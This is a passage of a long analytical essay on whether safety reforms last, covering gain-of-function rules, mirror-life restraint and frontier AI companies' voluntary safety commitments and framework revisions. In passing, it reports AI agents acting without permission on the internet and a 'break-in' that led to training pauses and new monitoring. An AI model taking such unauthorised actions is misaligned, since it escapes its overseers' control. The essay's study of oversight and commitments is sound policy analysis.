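Interest returned with Covid-19 and the argument over whether the virus had come from a laboratory. The government replaced its review system in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stop to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a pathogen harmful new properties, such as spreading more easily. NIH announced its first steps within two days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. But in September, Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed its own deadline for a permanent policy. The policy came out more than ten months late.

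The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven dangerous results, if the harm to society could be serious. It also contains the routine machinery that people who expect attention to fade would ask for:

- Institutions must train their researchers every year and keep a record of who has accepted the policy.
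- An independent body reviews borderline proposals, and may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is safe.
- Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set most of this up, so nobody can yet say how well it works. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would hinder the response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight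 of foreign collaboration* reports.

Neither prediction fits these 14 years very well. Attention faded after 2014, but new alarms kept reviving it, and each time the government responded by changing the terms of its grants. Oversight survived, but the rules changed so often that laboratories could hardly build habits around them.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one of them. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets partly by shape, so they might fail to stop it.

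Biologists used to find the idea of making mirror bacteria exciting. Ornes describes a 2019 workshop at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) fund it. Tom Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, writes that the NSF gave $4 million that year to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of the researchers who shared the grant.

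Meanwhile, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was studying the dangers of mirror cells with money from Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety fellowships. In February 2022 he described them over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. A larger group, including Adamala, then spent months trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. They failed, and in December 2024 they published a warning in *Science* alongside a 299-page report.

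Adamala was embarrassed not to have seen the danger first. According to Ireland, some signatories of the warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. So argument changed what these experts thought and did, which months of debate about AI largely failed to do for the Forecasting Research Institute's participants. One likely reason is that the biologists could break the claim into smaller questions, such as how immune cells detect bacteria, and ask someone who knew the answer.

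The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other funders then said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The US policy of July 2026 names mirror organisms in a footnote to its list of banned research. Britain's main public funder went less far and added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be building a mirror organism (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

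That is encouraging but not yet a hard test, because experts think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, so most researchers have given up a distant ambition rather than a working project. Some also doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist in British Columbia, points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should still work.

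The harder disagreement is about mirror ribosomes. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and Adamala thinks that anyone who had a mirror version could make a mirror organism fairly easily. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could make useful drugs more efficiently, and he thinks they are far from being alive. How the field treats mirror ribosomes will be better evidence of how strong its restraint is than the absence of mirror bacteria.

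### Teaching scientists to look for danger

Some reformers would rather train scientists to notice risks habitually than wait for the next scare. *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective* argues that people can cultivate a culture of responsibility but cannot legislate one.

From the mid-2000s, two British academics, Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, held seminars with thousands of life scientists in more than a dozen countries and found that most had hardly considered how others might misuse their research. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports similar findings from conversations with more than 40 people in Swiss universities. Most accepted a duty to society beyond what the law requires, but they disliked formal controls, and the conversations identified only one research institute with guidelines that went beyond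 the usual safety and ethics rules. Both projects recorded what scientists knew and said but did not check what they did in the laboratory.

Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, came a little closer to measuring conduct. They surveyed 127 life scientists at a leading US university in early 2022, asking some about accidents, some about deliberate misuse and some about publishing dangerous information. Participants said how often a typical colleague should consider the risk and how often they themselves considered it.

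| Risk | Met or exceeded their own standard | Had received training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 7 of 25 | 70% |
| Deliberate misuse | 2 of 31 | 13% |
| Publishing dangerous information | 8 of 28 | 7% |

Only about a fifth of the scientists did as much as they expected of others, although large majorities felt responsible for all three risks. The gap resembles the one between what AI researchers endorse and what their field has done. Training doesn't clearly explain who met the standard, since scientists were about as likely to meet it for publishing dangerous information, which hardly any had studied, as for accidents. The groups are small, and the scientists reported how often they think about a risk, which may not show whether they take precautions such as wearing gloves.

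Accident training was the only kind most participants had received, and it was also the kind institutions required. That suggests rules and culture are less separate than the Canadian article implies. A rule can at least get people to attend training, although Ontario's surgical checklists show that requiring a practice may have little effect.

One of the expert committees of 2014 urged laboratories to strengthen their biosafety culture, and in 2019 Dana Perkins and colleagues reviewed the published work on the subject. Such a review can help an institution define a good culture and look for signs of one, but it doesn't test whether a course makes people more careful.

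iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms, has more direct control over conduct. Teams must describe their safety precautions, get permission before using organisms or parts that are not on an approved list, and keep everything they engineer inside the laboratory. Organisers can disqualify teams that break the rules. The forms therefore concern real projects, and a student learns to ask about safety before she starts. But they cover only the months when a prize depends on compliance. To find out whether the habit lasts, somebody would have to compare former competitors' later work with that of similar biologists who never entered.

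### What helped some changes last

Four episodes are too few to establish a general rule, especially since people tend to remember the scares that had lasting effects. Still, some conditions seem to have mattered more than others.

The pause was easier to start because few people had to be persuaded. Forty flu researchers could agree on a letter, and they would probably have noticed if one of them had gone back to work. But the group's small size didn't prolong the pause once its members wanted it to end.

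Control of funding did more, because nearly everyone working on recombinant DNA in 1975 depended on public grants. NIH could therefore turn an agreement among scientists into a condition of employment for people who had never agreed to it. Control through public funding is still limited. The 2026 ban covers research that the government funds, and the White House acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation.

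It also helped that what to avoid was clear. A biologist can tell whether she is trying to build a mirror bacterium, but may find it much harder to judge whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk" of making a virus more harmful. At a meeting on mirror biology, Gérard Escher of the Geneva foundation GESDA argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). But a narrow line may leave too little margin for error. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, wants a line far enough back that crossing it slightly does no harm, which would mean including the disputed ribosomes.

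Finally, the lasting restrictions cost companies little. No company sells mirror bacteria or has plans that depend on them. Recombinant DNA fits this pattern less neatly, because *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how commercial hopes for gene splicing already competed with safety concerns before Asilomar. However, the moratorium was short, and the guidelines allowed companies to go ahead with future products. An outright NIH ban on the technique might have been much less durable.

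### How far the comparison with AI holds

Quartz compares the Berg committee's letter to Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. In both cases, respected insiders publicly raised a worry about their own field and got a hearing that outsiders might not have. The similarity holds only for how the two episodes began. Berg's letter named experiments to stop and led to a meeting within seven months, and a funder was ready to enforce the result.

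InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* recounts Berg's doubt that scientists could repeat Asilomar. In a 2008 essay, he wrote that most of the researchers in 1975 worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for companies that put commercial considerations first. This difference is the most serious obstacle to copying Asilomar in AI. Frontier developers pay for their own research and sell the results, so no single funder can do what NIH did.

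Oehm thinks mirror life is easier to debate than technologies that are both very useful and very dangerous, because mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not much use. AI developers can seldom separate the useful from the dangerous this easily. A model that can find flaws in software helps both those who defend a network and those who attack it, so banning the ability would remove something customers want.

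Mirror life also differs from AI in timing. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe says that people concerned about mirror life have "the luxury of time", whereas in fields such as AI people are already trying to catch up. Researchers can give up a project that might succeed in 20 years much more easily than a company can withdraw a product with a billion users.

These differences are a reason not to rely on a meeting of well-meaning experts, but they count less against formal rules like those that followed Asilomar. A government could attach safety conditions to its AI contracts, and a law can bind companies that take no public money. Biologists' experience also gives AI companies a reason to act while people are still worried. One of the two committees set up after the 2014 accidents took more than a year to report, and the government never fully carried out about half of the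 committees' recommendations.

### How to tell whether an AI reform has lasted

The method Haines and Gronvall used would work for AI. An outside evaluator could write down now what OpenAI promised after the break-in, including the compulsory monitoring and the 30-minute rule for serious alerts, then check each promise against internal records after one, three and eight years. The later checks would be more informative, because by then many of the people who dealt with the break-in will have left.

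The evaluator would learn most from a period without serious incidents. When incidents occur every few months, strict monitoring shows only that people are still frightened. But if a year passes without one and the company still uses about the same share of its computing power for monitoring, the change has probably become routine.

The evaluator could also run unannounced drills. A realistic false alert the night before a release would show whether the staff on duty, some of them hired since 2026, pause the work within half an hour. She could then check how the company handles small warnings, like the one in May 2026 that led to no action. Records of who heard about similar sightings in 2028, and how soon, would show whether the company had fixed that weakness or only the particular gaps the agents used.

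A company can drop a precaution without having forgotten why it adopted it. NIH, for example, relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA because years of experiments had gone better than people feared. The evaluator would need to see the reasons the company gave at the time, and whether anyone had tested the system without the precaution before removing it. It would be a bad sign if the only reason recorded was that a release was late.

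## Do voluntary commitments hold when competitors do not follow?

Delaying a release matters most to a company when a competitor is about to launch. People who rely on professional norms and pressure from employees expect safety commitments to hold even then, because once one company makes a promise, staff and customers start to expect the same from others, and breaking it becomes embarrassing. Critics expect competition to weaken these commitments, because a company that keeps a costly one can lose business to a company that never made it. Both sides can cite Google, which kept its 2018 pledge on weapons for more than six years before dropping it.

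Much of the disagreement comes down to what a company gains by racing while its competitors hold back.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a stronger model. Each can be cautious and finish its safety tests first, or it can race. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for a company, counting profit, reputation and its own wish to avoid a disaster. Alder's number comes first.

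| Prisoner's dilemma | Birch is cautious | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is cautious | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Alder races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Birch waits, Alder gets 5 by racing and 4 by waiting. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and nothing by waiting. Alder does better by racing either way, and so does Birch. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had waited.

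The assurance game changes only the payoff for racing alone, which falls from 5 to 3. It might fall, for example, because customers distrust a company that skipped its tests or because the company's managers fear an accident.

| Assurance game | Birch is cautious | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is cautious | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Alder races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Alder now prefers to wait if Birch waits and to race if Birch races, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks Birch is to wait. If it thinks the chance is 50%, waiting is worth 2 on average and racing 2.5, so Alder races. At 80%, waiting is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so Alder waits. The two options are worth the same when the chance is two in three.

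A public statement can therefore change what both companies do in the assurance game. If both sign a declaration that they would rather wait, their preference becomes common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A private message from Birch would do less, because Birch might still expect Alder to race, and so race in self-defence. In the prisoner's dilemma, the declaration changes nothing, because even if Alder is certain that Birch will wait, Alder gets 5 from racing and 4 from waiting.

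Declarations can also be unreliable in the assurance game. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player in this position wants the other player to cooperate even if it doesn't plan to cooperate itself. If Alder intends to race, it gets 3 when Birch waits and only 2 when Birch races, so it would still sign the declaration to encourage Birch to wait. A delayed launch is better evidence of Alder's intentions because Alder gives something up by delaying.

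Axios calls the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma. Amodei describes something closer to an assurance game, in which responsible companies attract staff and customers, and their competitors have to match them. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In both games, a slowdown that binds everyone is better than a race, so signing "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't show which game an executive is in.

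### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A year later, nine more companies had joined. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the promises. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. For protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

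A company scored zero when the researchers found no relevant disclosure, but it may still have protected its models, since companies have good reason to keep some security arrangements private. The scores also lack a comparison with similar companies that promised nothing. They are therefore weak evidence that competition made any company break a promise, though they do show how little outsiders could confirm, which is a problem in either game.

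### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are a better test because some of them included a promise to stop. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted largely of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it couldn't do so in time.

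OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later, and 12 of the 20 published a framework.

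The commitment had spread to competitors before any law required it, and it seems to have changed some conduct. Anthropic (2026) says its policy led it to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025 and says some other companies have since introduced similar filters. But Anthropic also says the cost was reasonable, so the episode doesn't show what it would do if keeping a promise meant falling behind competitors.

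The frameworks spread widely, but their content was much less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded all 12 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with a reason and supporting quotations for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies could have promised far more by copying others, since a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

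Those industries had decades to develop their methods, so the standard is hard for AI companies to meet. But vague wording is a problem under any standard. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. A company can hardly break a promise to consider something, so companies could keep many of these commitments under any competitive pressure without limiting what they do.

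### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if competitors are less careful. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic's version of this clause changed. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

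OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar clause that applied if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had changed before making any adjustment, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

Such a clause makes sense in the assurance game, because a company is more willing to promise caution if it won't be left keeping the promise alone. But the least careful company could end up setting the standard. If five companies have the clause and one drops a safeguard, the other four could drop theirs without breaking their commitments. The company that wants to relax its rules also decides whether a competitor's safeguards are equivalent, often without being able to inspect them.

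### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version on 24 February 2026. The table compares the main commitments, based on Williams and Freund's account and the new policy.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy models without safeguards that kept risks acceptable | No general promise to pause, but promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
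| Protection against theft by governments | Required for some future models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Models that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic would make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such duty, and a higher threshold for advanced research abilities |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
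| Future work | Stricter safeguards set out in advance | A public roadmap of safety goals that are not binding |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy gives competition as the reason for the rewrite and says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that an executive made the same point to *Time*, questioning the sense of unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

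That situation is the cell of the payoff table where Alder waits, Birch races and Alder gets nothing. Anthropic added that it had "not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise before any competitor had forced the choice, because it expected competition to make keeping the promise too great a disadvantage. This supports the critics and suggests that competition can weaken a commitment earlier than they might expect.

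Anthropic had other reasons. The US government had turned from regulation towards competitiveness. Anthropic's tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Some of the strongest security measures might also be impossible without government help. Even a company with no competitors would have faced these testing and security problems.

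Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also changed Anthropic's default from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted the new approach, each could wait indefinitely for another to go first. Williams and Freund also worry that competitors will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

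### Changes that companies did not point out

People could argue about Anthropic's pause because the company announced the change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies change their commitments without announcing it. Zhu collected the public versions of all 12 companies' frameworks, and any explanations they gave for revising them, then traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered any of six things, such as what triggers a commitment or how strongly it binds.

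Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight revisions came with an explanation, and for 64% of their 392 material changes, the reader would not learn this. The figure is 30% without the changes where the company mentioned the general type of commitment but left readers to find the details.

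The table shows seven of the 12 revisions and uses the stricter measure.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Changes the company did not fully identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
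| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation published |

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the rate of AI progress. It removed the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

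Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for checking it, and personally settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently, and the models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether an announcement was full or partial. The direction of the results stayed the same when other models did the coding, but the exact percentages are less certain. Every change also counts equally, so dropping a promise to pause counts the same as deleting an item from a list.

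Zhu doesn't test whether competition caused the changes. Lawyers may have prompted some of them, since California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework. Meta made its many additions while regulation was increasing, so they are weak evidence that voluntary promises grow stronger without outside pressure.

### Telling learning from retreat

Companies can reply that they revise their frameworks as they learn. In 2023 language models mostly answered questions in a chat window, and rules written for them may not suit agents that run code for hours. A company that could never change its promises would also make vaguer ones. After its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushed tests were worse. The change made the rule easier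 to keep, but the reason is plausible.

Three questions help distinguish a company that has learned something from one that is retreating: did it announce the change, did it explain it, and did it replace what it removed with something that does a similar job? Anthropic announced and explained its decision to drop the promise to pause. But it never mentioned that the same rewrite removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI also left at least one change unannounced. It had promised to continue enabling access for outside researchers and governments, then made this discretionary without mentioning it in its 12-item list of changes.

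It is harder to say whether Anthropic found an adequate substitute. A Risk Report can reveal a danger, but it doesn't stop a release. The reports have at least exposed the company to criticism. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models under review were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

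Anthropic has also kept some promises under its roadmap. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself. Substitute commitments can also weaken. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. By July, the policy limited this promise to a group of at least 200 employees, with lightly redacted copies for the rest. Anthropic announced the change and said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely.

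On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks later, it removed the requirement that would have applied once they could. It had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which covered some of the same issues. Even so, outsiders can learn little about whether a company would have followed a rule if it removes the rule just before it takes effect.

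Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many of its earlier commitments, and treats this as a question of trust. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the loss of the pause commitment, then came to think that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. Both points can be right, because admitting that it broke one promise makes the company's explanations more believable but gives competitors less reason to rely on its next promise, and the assurance game depends on that reliance.

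### Conditional pledges and shared checks

A company that fears being cautious alone can promise to be cautious if others are. Anthropic's current policy contains three such pledges:

- If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it can.
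- If one competitor has a better safeguard that costs about the same, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The pledge that depends on every competitor is the closest to an assurance game, but it may seldom apply. If there are five competitors, and each independently has a 90% chance of showing that its safeguards are strong, there is only a 59% chance that all five will. Conditional pledges can also leave every company waiting for another to start. Companies could avoid this by signing a pledge that takes effect once, say, four named developers have joined.

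Verification would help more, because it can change the expected payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alder and Birch both promise to wait, and Birch will start racing as soon as it catches Alder cheating. If Birch catches it immediately, Alder gets 2 from racing instead of 5. If Birch has a 50% chance of catching it, racing gets Alder 3.5 on average, which is less than the 4 it gets by keeping its word. With these numbers, Alder does better by keeping its word if the chance of being caught is more than one in three.

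A developer that secretly breaks a commitment may be difficult to catch. When Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in June 2026, it warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company wanted several leading developers to agree on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it.

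METR now has staff at, or agreements with, both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping a shared promise without revealing technical secrets. The companies would first need to make the same promise, OpenAI would have to allow broader access than its pilots provide, and neither company could have the right to redact what METR told the other.

Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of prosecution may deter companies from such agreements even where a court would side with them, and proposes new laws or official guidance to protect safety agreements. Companies can already cooperate in some ways, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models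 in a 2025 pilot, but agreeing to delay products carries more legal risk.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI has argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules. A law avoids both the deadlock and the cartel problem. September's White House accord is somewhere between a pledge and a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta and xAI signed it alongside more cautious competitors, and that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

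### A record that would settle the dispute

Most voluntary commitments provide little evidence about whether developers keep them when competitors do not follow, because keeping them has never required much sacrifice. A useful record would start with every specific promise a frontier developer has made, including those it kept without publicity. For each promise, an evaluator would note when it first required a substantial sacrifice, such as a delay, and whether competitors were under the same restriction. The evaluator would then check what the company did, using release dates, internal decisions and test logs rather than its announcements.

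The critics are right if companies drop promises mainly in the months before those promises would apply, and mainly where a competitor has made no equivalent promise. They are wrong if companies keep burdensome promises about as often whether or not competitors are free to race. The record should also show how often competitors adopt a precaution after one company goes first, because companies in an assurance game should follow a credible first move.

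OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic then did the same, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Both companies had found their agents acting without permission on the internet, so each had its own reason to stop, and the pauses may not show caution spreading between competitors.

Anthropic has since provided a cleaner test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a filing on 10 November, Anthropic said, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei presented the company's steps as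 voluntary, nine months after it had dropped its promise to pause.

The pause began too recently to show whether competitors will also hold back, but how it ends will be informative. Anthropic could publish a list now of the work it wants to finish before releasing another advanced model, and let METR confirm when that work is done. If a competitor launches a stronger model in January and Anthropic resumes releases with half the list unfinished, competition will have ended the pause.
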